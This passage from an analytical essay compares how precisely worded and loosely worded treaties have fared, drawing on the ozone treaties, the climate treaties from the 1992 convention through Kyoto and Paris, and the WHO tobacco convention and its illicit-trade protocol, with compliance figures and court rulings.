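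Members have never used the two-thirds vote. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they had not voted on anything as of July 2026, when a contest for one committee seat threatened to force the Protocol's first vote. The possibility of losing a vote may have made reluctant governments more willing to settle, but the record of unanimous decisions can't show whether it did.

Members also needed to know what limits they could safely demand. The Protocol requires them to review the limits at least every four years using reports from expert panels. One panel covers the science, another the effects on health and the environment, and another the available technology and its cost. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, so any government that called a deadline impossible had to argue with people who were already testing replacements.

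Trade rules gave states a reason to join. From 1990 members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later rules also banned exports to them. A country outside the treaty could therefore lose both suppliers and customers, and the loss grew as more countries joined. The rules also gave manufacturers much less reason to move to a country without limits. Members have extended this approach to later chemicals, and a similar ban on trade in HFCs with states outside the Kigali Amendment begins in 2033.

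Developing countries objected instead that rich countries had caused nearly all of the damage. The Protocol gave a ten-year grace period to those that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. The Multilateral Fund, which the London meeting created partly to bring in China and India, pays the extra cost of switching. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if those two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

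The fund is now under strain. In 2023 members agreed to a three-year package of almost $1 billion, the largest so far. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that the technology panel estimated needs of between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. In November 2026 members settled on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is between 41 and 57 per cent of the panel's estimate. If Chayes and Chayes are right that lack of capacity causes many breaches, a shortfall like this should eventually reduce compliance with the HFC limits.

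The Copenhagen meeting adopted a procedure for dealing with members that miss a limit. A ten-member Implementation Committee runs it, asks the member for an explanation and a plan, and can recommend help, a warning or the loss of trading rights. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would miss the 1996 deadline for CFCs. The other members restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close its factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000. Both the managerial school and its critics can cite this case in support, because Russia received money and also faced trade restrictions.

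### Compliance on paper and in the air

The Ozone Secretariat calculates that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, a figure that depends largely on what governments report. Atmospheric measurements provide a separate check, and in 2018 they did not match the reports.

Governments had reported almost no production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, since 2006. Its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily, even though old foam and refrigerators were still leaking it. A team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), found that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. It calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or a quarter. Leaks from old equipment could hardly explain a rise that size. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres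 had also widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii suggested it was in eastern Asia.

In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 confirmed that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan and models of the wind to trace an increase in emissions of about 7,000 tons a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

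China's government inspected factories and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before 2012. Scientists expected only a slight delay to the recovery of the ozone layer, provided the new production had stopped.

The exact limit mattered here because, with an allowance of zero, nobody could defend the new production as "appropriate". But detecting that production required measuring instruments in the right places, and the part of the increase whose source scientists could not locate may have come from regions without any.

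A similar gap exists for HFC-23, a by-product of making another refrigerant. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that in 2025 the Protocol's experts found that emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements exceeded reported and estimated emissions by 9,600 to 13,300 tons a year. Under the Protocol's weighting, this excess warms the climate as much as roughly 140 to 200 million tons of carbon dioxide. Members responded in November 2026 by encouraging governments to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions.

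### Whether the ozone layer is recovering

The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over the Antarctic have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

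The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to how well the treaty is working. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, yet the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over the Antarctic, and says recovery is still on track for later this century. The 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, and one of the scientists involved estimates that it could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

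The larger uncertainty may come from the Protocol's exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. The Protocol doesn't count them, on the assumption that little escapes. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes research suggesting that feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to ten years.

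### What the convention contributed

The order of events rules out the simplest story, in which the convention's duties and institutions produced the protocol.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention and the resolution on a protocol |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole |
| September 1986 | The main American industry group accepts some international limits on CFCs |
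| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | A NASA-led panel reports strong evidence against CFCs, and DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making them |
| September 1988 | The Vienna Convention enters into force |
| January 1989 | The Montreal Protocol enters into force |

The Vienna Convention did not become binding until a year after the Montreal Protocol was finished, and its conference of the parties had not met by the time the negotiations ended. If the convention helped the negotiations, it did so through the resolution and the contacts that governments had already made.

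The ozone hole, the popular alternative explanation, probably explains the London meeting better than the Montreal one. It alarmed the public in 1985, but scientists didn't establish that CFCs were the cause until after governments had adopted the protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled that it played little part in the formal talks.

American domestic politics explains more of what happened in 1987. An environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to regulate them. American companies therefore expected limits at home and wanted their European rivals to face them too. The government also had good reason to act alone. In 1988 the agency estimated that cutting CFCs as the protocol required would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits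 of about $1.4 trillion, even if no other country joined. Most of the benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the total is very rough, but the costs would have to be more than sixty times the estimate to exceed it.

The industry was also easy to regulate because a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter. These companies were also the most likely to sell the replacements. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, but in 1986 it said it could have some ready in about five years if governments created a market for them. The expectation of regulation therefore helped produce the substitutes. A scheduled negotiation may have strengthened that expectation, though a court deadline in the largest market probably did more.

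The best argument that the convention gave governments useful time is that the controls they would have signed in 1985 could have kept attention on the wrong measure for years. A ban on spray cans would not have covered refrigeration, foam and solvents, and a cap on production capacity would have let European output grow. Because the convention left the choice of controls open, governments had time to hold the workshops, where experts compared the proposals by their effect on the ozone layer. The protocol then limited total production and consumption, and let each country decide which uses to cut. This also supports the idea that vague wording is most useful while the facts are still in doubt.

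But governments could have held the workshops without the convention. Even if the 1985 conference had failed to agree on a convention, it could have passed the same resolution. The lawsuit and the Antarctic research would still have gone ahead, and the industry would still have had the same fears. If the United States had regulated its own companies, it would probably have pressed other countries to follow.

 

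A protocol would therefore probably have come anyway, but bringing it forward even slightly would have made a weak treaty worthwhile. If every step of the Copenhagen schedule had come two years later, the country that used 100,000 tons in 1986 could have used at least 200,000 tons more, an increase of 40 per cent. Nobody has shown that the convention brought the protocol forward by two years, or by any particular amount. At most, Benveniste and colleagues would credit the convention's goal with giving some encouragement to governments that were already willing.

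After 1987, members moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete ban under a protocol that already had numbers, dates and trade restrictions. This tightening is evidence for starting with a modest but exact limit and making it easy to change. It is weak evidence for vague wording, although people often cite it that way.

The convention's clearest contribution came three decades later, with the Kigali Amendment's limits on HFCs. HFCs don't deplete ozone, so it wasn't obvious that an ozone treaty could cover them. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the legal justification was the Vienna Convention's general duty to prevent harm, which extends to changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. That argument would have been much harder to make if the convention had listed only CFCs. The broad wording permitted the amendment, but members still had to want it, and they had a working fund, known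 substitutes and almost thirty years of experience with the same kind of limit.

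## Climate from the 1992 convention to Kyoto and Paris

The climate treaties began much as the ozone treaties did. Governments signed a loosely worded convention in 1992, and in 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set exact, binding limits on emissions. But they never tightened those limits much. In 2015 they turned to the Paris Agreement, under which each state chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it.

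All three treaties are legally binding. They differ in which duties they make binding and in how exactly they state them.

### An aim for the year 2000

Article 4.2 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change applies to the developed countries and former communist European states listed in the treaty's Annex I. It does not require any of them to return to 1990 emissions by 2000, although it seems to set that as a target.

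Under subparagraph (a), each listed country "shall adopt national policies" to limit its emissions. This is binding, but almost any policy would satisfy it. The date is in the same subparagraph, where the parties merely recognise that a return to "earlier levels" by the end of the decade would help. The year 1990 appears in subparagraph (b), which requires each country to report on its policies, "with the aim of returning individually or jointly to their 1990 levels". Countries must therefore adopt policies and report on them, but the emissions level is only an aim. The European Community read the article this way when it approved the treaty, describing a commitment to take measures with an aim.

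The article also contains a caveat about countries' different starting points and economic structures, and the phrase "individually or jointly" gives them the option of meeting the aim as a group. In 2000 the listed countries together emitted slightly less than in 1990, but only because industry had collapsed in the former Soviet bloc. American emissions had risen by more than a tenth, yet the United States could still say that the group had met the aim jointly.

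Article 4.2 was much firmer in requiring the first conference of the parties to review whether these duties were adequate. The conference met in Berlin in 1995, decided that they weren't, and gave negotiators until 1997 to agree on numerical limits for the industrialised countries. The case that a convention helped produce its protocol is stronger for climate than for ozone, because the climate convention's own review clause started the negotiations.

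### Kyoto's binding limits

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, 37 industrialised countries and the European Union accepted individual limits on six greenhouse gases. Together, the limits required an average cut of 5.2 per cent from 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012.

The protocol turned each limit into a stock of allowances. Suppose a country emitted 100 million tons in 1990 and accepted a limit of 92 per cent of that level. It receives 460 million allowances for the five years, each covering one ton. If it emits 480 million tons, it needs another 20 million allowances or credits. It can buy them from another country with a limit, or earn them by paying for emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries. If it still falls short, it loses 1.3 allowances from its next five-year stock for each one missing.

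A standing body of experts, the enforcement branch, ruled on compliance. Huggins (2015), in *The Desirability of Depoliticization*, calls the protocol's efforts to take politics out of this process remarkable, but finds that they only partly succeeded. The penalty reduced a country's allowances for the following period, so a country could escape it by refusing to accept a limit for that period.

The Kyoto Protocol's exact limits kept out its most important potential member, the United States. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any protocol that exempted developing countries from new limits. President Clinton signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. To enter into force, the protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions. Without the United States, it could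 reach that share only if Russia joined. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect the following February.

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but they were nearly a fifth above that level when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the first commitment period ended, so nobody formally found Canada in breach of its limit.

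### Full compliance in the first period

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol complied with it. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, checked the final figures for the 36 countries that took part fully. Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland emitted more than their limits. The combined excess of these nine countries was only about 1 per cent of the emissions the protocol capped, and they covered it with allowances and credits from elsewhere.

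Together, the 36 countries emitted an average of 2.4 billion tons a year less than their limits allowed. Most of this gap came from "hot air", the spare allowances of post-Soviet countries whose emissions had already collapsed when they accepted generous limits. For example, a country that emitted 100 million tons in 1990 and had a limit of 100 per cent of that level would receive 500 million allowances for five years. If it now emitted 60 million tons a year, it would need only 300 million and could sell the other 200 million without having done anything to cut emissions.

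Shishlov and colleagues put hot air at 2.2 billion tons a year. Generous rules for counting forests and other land use provided another 0.4 billion. If the United States and Canada had taken part, they would have reduced the surplus by about 1 billion. Shishlov and colleagues conclude that the group would still have met its overall limit with any one of three changes, which are removing the hot air, removing the land-use rules, or including the two North American countries. Two of these changes together could have made it miss. By subtraction, the group would have missed by about 0.2 billion tons a year without hot air and the land-use rules, and by about 0.8 billion without hot air but with the two countries.

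The good compliance record also depends on which countries were counted. The United States never joined, and Canada left before the assessment. If both had been members and emitted as they did, the main finding would have been that two of the largest members missed their targets.

Governments agreed in Doha in 2012 to amend the Kyoto Protocol, adding a second period with an average cut of 18 per cent from 1990 levels over 2013–2020. Japan and Russia refused to accept new limits, and the remaining countries with limits produced only about 15 per cent of world emissions. The amendment did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

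### Estimates of Kyoto's effect

The UN climate secretariat reports that the countries with limits cut their emissions by 22 per cent in the first period, after promising a cut of about 5 per cent. Researchers disagree about how much of that fall would have happened without the protocol.

Several early studies estimated that Kyoto reduced emissions by 7 to 10 per cent. Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, argue that these results are spurious because emissions in rich countries and in other countries were already on different paths before 1997. Suppose each group emits 100 units in 1997. Rich countries' emissions are flat both before and after that year, while other countries' emissions grow by 2 per cent a year throughout and reach 122 units by 2007. A researcher who assumes that both groups would have grown at the same rate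 will credit Kyoto with an 18 per cent reduction, even though neither group's trend changed.

To avoid this, Almer and Winkler used the synthetic control method on 15 Western countries. For each country, they built a weighted average of places without emissions limits, choosing the weights that best matched the country's carbon dioxide emissions and economy before it ratified the protocol. This average estimates what the country would have emitted without the protocol. They made one set of averages from fairly wealthy countries without limits and another from American states. They then did the same for 19 places that never had a limit. They counted the gap between a country's actual and estimated emissions as significant only if it was larger than the gaps for all 19 of these places, after adjusting for how well each average had fitted beforehand.

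They found one significant reduction, in Belgium in 2005. The results changed little whether they used the protocol's adoption or its entry into force as the starting point. The later published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, describes the result as "very little evidence" of a reduction.

However, this is a weak test for a modest effect, because the estimates for single countries are rough. British emissions in 2010 were 54 per cent above those of the mixture of countries and 25 per cent above those of the mixture of American states, and the second gap is significant by the test's standard. Kyoto can't have raised British emissions by a quarter, so the mixtures must be missing something large, and errors of that size could easily hide a cut of 7 per cent.

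Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, found such a cut using a related method, which estimates the average effect across the ratifying industrialised countries as a group. The method uses countries without emissions limits to estimate what influences all countries' emissions over time, then predicts what the ratifying countries would have emitted under those influences alone. In an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun defends studying the group on the grounds that the agreement is collective and a country that cuts emissions alone achieves little.

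Averaging across countries also reduces random error. If the estimate for each country is typically wrong by 20 per cent and the errors are independent, the average over 36 countries is wrong by only about 3 per cent. But the errors probably aren't independent, since recessions and fuel prices affect many countries at once. Averaging also can't fully explain the disagreement, because Almer and Winkler plotted the averages for their countries too and saw no reduction in emissions. The choice of countries and the method of predicting their emissions must also matter.

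Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari (2026) report in *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* that Kyoto lowered carbon dioxide emissions by about 9 per cent and that the Doha Amendment had no clear effect. They appear to count every state as affected once it ratified, although most of the ratifying states, including China, had no emissions limit. Their analysis therefore provides little evidence about whether numerical limits work.

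Bayer and Aklin (2020) offer better evidence of how the protocol might have had an effect. In *The European Union emissions trading system reduced CO2*, they estimate that the European carbon market cut CO2 emissions by 1.2 billion tons between 2008 and 2016, almost half the reduction EU governments had promised under Kyoto. The EU set up that market largely to meet its Kyoto limits, though it might have adopted some climate policy anyway.

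Kyoto probably reduced its members' emissions by a few per cent, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it had no effect. Even if Maamoun's estimate of a 7 per cent reduction is right, most of the fall had other causes. If emissions were 22 per cent below 1990 levels and would have been 7 per cent higher, or slightly more, without the protocol, they would still have fallen by about 16 per cent.

### Binding procedures and voluntary results in Paris

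The Paris Agreement of 2015 shifted the binding duties from achieving results to following procedures. Each party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" climate pledges, must submit a new one every five years, and must report on its progress. The parties also review their collective progress every five years. These duties apply to rich and poor countries alike, though the poorest have some leeway in reporting.

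Each government decides what to pledge. It has to pursue domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" the pledge, almost the same phrase as in the 1992 convention. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, but the agreement doesn't specify by how much. A committee oversees compliance, and the agreement requires it to be "non-punitive".

On the last day of the Paris negotiations, the draft said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with absolute emissions targets for their whole economies. The American delegation objected because a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval, and the French hosts changed the word to "should" as a technical correction. This allowed President Obama to join the agreement without a Senate vote, and President Trump could later leave without one.

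States have not complied well even with the exact procedures. The deadline for pledges covering the years to 2035 was February 2025, and fewer than 15 of the 195 parties met it. By the end of September, 64 had submitted one. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme counted new pledges from around two-thirds of all countries, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Some governments were late because they wanted their pledges to be credible, but the rest evidently did not hurry to meet a clear deadline that carried no penalty.

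The pledged cuts are also small. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that, if governments carry them out in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11 to 15 per cent below the 2025 level. The UN's most ambitious remaining scenario, in which warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100, requires a 45 per cent cut by 2035.

Two groups of analysts have estimated the warming that would follow by 2100.

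| | UN Environment Programme, October 2026 | Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.8°C | 2.7°C |
| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6°C | 2.6°C |
| Those pledges plus long-term targets | – | 2.1°C |

The UN figures come from Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026), and the others from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). Projected warming under the 2035 pledges differs from that under current policies by only 0.1 or 0.2°C, so together the pledges require governments to do little more than they are already doing. The lower figure, 2.1°C, depends on targets that are mostly decades away. Climate Action Tracker judges that the latest round of pledges did not meaningfully improve the outlook.

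The United States first left the Paris Agreement in November 2020 and rejoined three months later. Its second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026, according to a formal notice to the parties, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025). It is also due to leave the 1992 convention on 27 February 2027, according to a later notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). No other country has announced that it wants to leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*.

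Leaving the convention makes a return to Paris harder because only members of the convention can join the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). A future president would have to rejoin both, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval would still be enough. The direct effect of losing the American targets on temperature projections is small, at 0.06–0.07°C according to Climate Action Tracker. The larger risk is that other governments will do less in response.

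### What the International Court of Justice added

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion that governments are not free to make whatever climate pledges they like. Until recently many governments had assumed that they were. The UN General Assembly had asked for the opinion in 2023 after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state.

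The court said that governments have limited discretion over their pledges. Each pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the pledges together must be capable of achieving the 1.5°C goal. Governments must also make a serious effort to carry out their pledges, and the court expects more of countries with greater means and larger past emissions.

Suppose that States A and B both pledge a 30 per cent cut and both achieve 22 per cent. State A passed laws that could reasonably have delivered 30 per cent, but some of the new power stations were late. State B passed no laws, and its emissions fell because of a recession. On the court's reading, A has probably complied and B probably hasn't.

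The court also found that every state has a duty under customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally, to prevent significant harm to the climate. This duty applies outside the treaties, so the United States can't escape it by withdrawing from them. A government might breach it by failing to control emissions from fossil fuels, for instance by licensing or subsidising producers.

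The opinion therefore did much more to strengthen states' obligations than to make them precise. "Highest possible ambition" is still vague, and the court set no numerical target for any country. An advisory opinion isn't binding in itself, and the court can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its authority. The opinion may have more influence in national courts, where campaigners can already sue their own governments.

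### Whether the rules grew stronger

The answer depends on the measure and on which treaty is the starting point.

| | Convention, 1992 | Kyoto, 1997 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to reach an emissions level | None | Yes, for 37 countries and the EU | None |
| Precision of that level | A baseline and a date, in separate clauses | A percentage for each country | Each state decides |
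| Membership | Nearly every state | Nearly every state, but few with limits | Nearly every state, almost all with pledges |
| Emissions | No clear effect | Members' emissions perhaps a few per cent lower | Slower global growth, for several possible reasons |

Japan and Germany had a stronger duty to reach a target in 2008, under Kyoto, than they have under Paris. The Paris Agreement was the first climate treaty to require any target of China and India, which together now emit more than all the countries that had Kyoto limits. Its procedures are more exact than those of the 1992 convention and apply to far more states. Governments gave up Kyoto's binding results to get wider membership, but the United States has now left.

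Emissions are the most important measure, and they are still very high, at about 58.4 billion tons in 2025, almost the same as the year before. Carbon Brief reports that they grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. If the earlier rate had continued from 2016, emissions in 2025 would have been about 5 billion tons higher. The Paris Agreement accounts for at most part of this slowdown, because solar and wind power became cheap over the same years, partly thanks to policies that began before 2015, and the pandemic cut emissions in 2020.

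### Whether the 1992 convention held back later progress

Critics of the convention argue that starting with a loose treaty did lasting harm, because negotiators put off the difficult decisions but fixed the structure in which governments would later make them. The first part of that structure was Annex I, a list of countries that largely reflected who was rich in 1992. The Berlin meeting used the list to decide which countries would get emission limits under Kyoto, a choice the US Senate objected to. Article 4.2 allowed the conference to add a country to the list only with that country's approval. South Korea joined the OECD, the group of developed economies, in 1996 but never joined the list. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide in about 2006 and still had no limit.

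The convention also left the voting rule unsettled. At the first conference, governments couldn't agree on how many votes a decision should need. They have since applied the draft rules of procedure without the voting rule, so they take important decisions by consensus. In Copenhagen in 2009, a handful of states, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, prevented the conference from adopting a deal that most leaders had accepted.

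Defenders can reply that the list reflected a real dispute. Developing countries believed that the countries that had caused most of the problem should act first, and they would have insisted on this in any treaty. Without the list, they might not have joined. The division was also not permanent, since the Paris Agreement does not use the annexes. Under majority voting, the parties could have adopted a stricter protocol, but they could not have forced the outvoted states to ratify it. The ozone treaties allow voting, but their members have still set limits by consensus.

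The reply about voting is fairly convincing. The reply about the list is less so, because governments took 18 years to get from Kyoto to an agreement under which every state had to set a target. The list was one of the most precise parts of the 1992 treaty, so the delay can't be blamed on vague wording. The mistake was to specify which countries would act first without setting a date for the others to follow. The Montreal Protocol did set a date, ending its grace period for poor countries after ten years.

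## Tobacco control and its single protocol

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It had 183 members by March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Unlike the ozone and climate conventions, it set some exact rules for national law from the start, but other clauses leave nearly everything to governments. This makes it possible to compare firm and loose wording within one treaty, with the same members and secretariat.

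### Clauses with and without deadlines

The treaty text (WHO, 2003) sets deadlines for two of its main duties. Each member must regulate tobacco packaging within three years of joining and act on advertising within five. The text sets no deadline for smoke-free places or taxes.

The packaging clause is the most exact of the four. Warnings must rotate, appear in the country's main language and cover at least 30 per cent of a packet's main surfaces, all of which is easy to check. The smoke-free clause is just as binding, but it requires only "effective" measures that provide protection from smoke, and a government could claim that a ventilated smoking room does this. The tax clause is the loosest. It recognises that taxes are an effective way to reduce smoking, but it protects each member's right to set its own and says only that members "should" adopt the measures it lists "as appropriate".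 The only firm duty it imposes is to report tax rates.

The advertising clause sets an exact date but is looser about what members must do by then. They must introduce a "comprehensive ban", but only as far as their constitutions allow, and for cross-border advertising only within the "technical means available" to them.

The treaty's secretariat changed most of its survey questions in 2025, so the last figures on the original measures are in the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global Progress Report* (2023). They cover 182 members and are self-reported by governments. WHO also makes its own assessments. The latest counts for three of the measures are in *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), a release from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The count for tax is in *Eleventh session of the Conference of the Parties (COP11)* (2025), a statement by the NCD Alliance,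 a coalition of health groups.

| | Deadline in the treaty | Members reporting some action, 2023 | Members reporting the full set of measures, 2023 | Countries meeting WHO's standard, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | 3 years | 90% | 56% | 110 |
| Advertising bans | 5 years | 80% | 9% | 68 |
| Smoke-free places | None | 95% | 38% | 79 |
| Tax of at least 75% of the price | None | – | 21% | 40 |

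Whether a clause has a deadline is a poor guide to its rank. The two clauses with deadlines rank first and last on the full set of measures, and first and third in WHO's counts.

Some full sets are harder to meet than others, though. The advertising set has ten items, and a member must meet all of them to pass. One is a ban on tobacco advertising on the global internet, which only 24 per cent of members have, so no more than that share could have passed.

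Precise wording in the treaty may matter more than a deadline. In 2023, 145 members said they had a comprehensive advertising ban, but only 17 banned everything on the secretariat's list. At least 128 governments therefore describe an incomplete ban as comprehensive, and some of them can point to the caveats in the clause. A government whose warnings cover 20 per cent of the packet, which is below the minimum size, has no such excuse. Even so, 36 members had not reported warnings of the minimum size by 2023, although the deadline had passed for nearly all of them. The convention has no penalty for members that miss the deadline.

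The tax clause shows a similar difference. About 73 per cent of members had supplied enough data for the secretariat to calculate their tax burden, roughly what the firm reporting duty requires, but only 21 per cent taxed cigarettes at the recommended level. Reporting a tax rate is also far easier than raising it, which could explain some of the gap.

### Three verbs in one list

The packaging clause uses three strengths of wording in one list, which allows a finer comparison. Warnings "shall" cover at least 30 per cent of the packet, "should" cover 50 per cent or more, and "may" include pictures. In 2023, 80 per cent of members met the "shall" standard, 69 per cent the "should" standard and 73 per cent the "may" standard.

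A warning that covers half the packet also meets the 30 per cent minimum, so the number of members meeting the minimum can't be lower than the number reaching 50 per cent. The more informative result is that 126 of the 146 members that met the minimum also reached 50 per cent. Governments did what the treaty recommended or merely allowed nearly as often as what it required.

This doesn't fit well with Linos and Pegram's study of human rights agencies, in which features that the text only suggested were no more common than features it left out. One possible reason is that the softer verbs here come with exact content, so a health ministry that reads "50% or more" knows what to print even if nobody can force it to. Another possible reason is that the treaty's members later recommended large pictorial warnings in more detail, so by 2023 governments were no longer responding to the original verb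 alone.

### Other explanations for the gaps

The comparison covers only four clauses, so any other difference between them could explain the results. Negotiators may also have given deadlines to the duties they expected to be easiest, so the selection problem applies here too.

The most important difference is probably the burden on governments. Tobacco companies print the warnings, so a government has little to do or pay for beyond passing a law, which then stays in force. Taxes have to be raised as prices rise. If a government fixes a tax at two dollars a packet and prices in general double, the tax loses half its value although nobody voted to cut it. NCD Alliance reports that 76 countries have gone backwards on tobacco tax in recent years. A treaty clause that members must carry out again every year would show lower compliance than a one-off duty, however clearly the negotiators worded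 it.

Industry resistance also varies by measure, and PAHO notes that it is particularly strong against smoking bans in bars and restaurants. In the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), 66 of the 129 members that sent reports named industry interference as a barrier, and half of those 66 called it the main one. More members named a lack of staff (88) or money (87), which supports Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity.

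Constitutional law affects only some clauses. In 2025, 26 members said that their constitutions prevented a comprehensive advertising ban. These limits explain some of the low score for advertising, but far from all of it.

### Guidelines that add detail without a new treaty

Members have also made the treaty's vague clauses more precise since 2003, which complicates the comparison. The treaty instructed its conference of the parties to propose guidelines for several articles, including those on smoke-free places, packaging and advertising. The conference meets every two years, according to Bettcher's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*. Its guidelines need no ratification, but they aren't binding.

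The conference adopted guidelines on smoke-free places in 2007, on packaging and advertising in 2008, and on tax in 2014. The 2007 guidelines did the most to tighten a vague clause. Under them, protection means removing smoke entirely from indoor workplaces and public places, and ventilation is not enough. They also recommend that each member do this within five years of joining, a deadline that does not appear in the treaty, as the WHO FCTC Secretariat acknowledges.

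Officials have since begun to treat such recommendations almost as duties. The secretariat's 2023 report calls the smoke-free article "time-bound" and says that a third of members still need to "comply" with the 50 per cent standard for warnings. Some governments have followed the guidelines closely. Mexico used them for a complete ban on smoking in enclosed public spaces, and Canada took up a suggestion to print warnings on individual cigarettes.

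Many other members say they use the guidelines but don't follow their recommendations. In 2023, 75 per cent of members reported having used the guidelines on smoke-free places, yet only 38 per cent had complete smoking bans in all the settings that the secretariat checked. For advertising, the figures were 68 and 9 per cent.

The guidelines have had a clearer effect in court. Tobacco companies regularly challenge new laws, and the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2023) reports that national courts have upheld the laws that carry out the convention.

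Two international cases show how judges use a text that isn't binding. Philip Morris brought an investment claim against Uruguay over its requirement that warnings cover 80 per cent of each packet, and the arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016. They accepted that a country with limited resources could rely on evidence gathered under the convention instead of commissioning its own studies. In the same year, the European Union's Court of Justice upheld a ban on flavoured cigarettes, including menthol. The convention's guidelines urge members to restrict ingredients that make tobacco more palatable (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, 2026). The court agreed that the guidelines were not binding, but gave them weight because they drew on scientific evidence and governments had adopted them by consensus.

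World Trade Organization judges were more cautious about the guidelines. In 2018 a panel considered them among other evidence when it upheld Australia's plain packaging law, which bans logos and brand colours. But it refused to treat them as an international standard, which would have given the law a presumption of legality.

In all three cases the guidelines helped a government that already wanted to act. They are less useful against a reluctant government, because it can choose not to follow a recommendation.

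### The protocol on illicit trade

In 2006 the conference asked experts to outline two protocols, one on smuggling and one on cross-border advertising. It negotiated only the first, and dealt with advertising through the guidelines. Smuggling may have been the easier subject because it costs finance ministries tax revenue, so the protocol had supporters outside the health ministries.

Governments adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products in November 2012. The protocol and the convention each needed 40 ratifications to enter into force. The convention entered into force 21 months after its adoption, while the protocol took almost six years, until September 2018.

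The protocol is much more precise than most of the convention. Members must license manufacturers and importers, require companies to check their customers, and make smuggling an offence. They must also put a unique mark on every cigarette packet within five years of joining, and on other tobacco products within ten, so that investigators can trace seized goods to the point where they left the legal market.

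The protocol has far fewer members than the convention. In 2025, 69 members were due to report under the protocol, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade* (2025), compared with 183 under the convention. Only 46 of the 69 sent reports. China, which produces and consumes more cigarettes than any other country, had signed the protocol but not ratified it.

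| Duty under the protocol | Reporting members that carry it out, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Destroy or dispose of confiscated products | 94% |
| License cigarette manufacturers | 80% |
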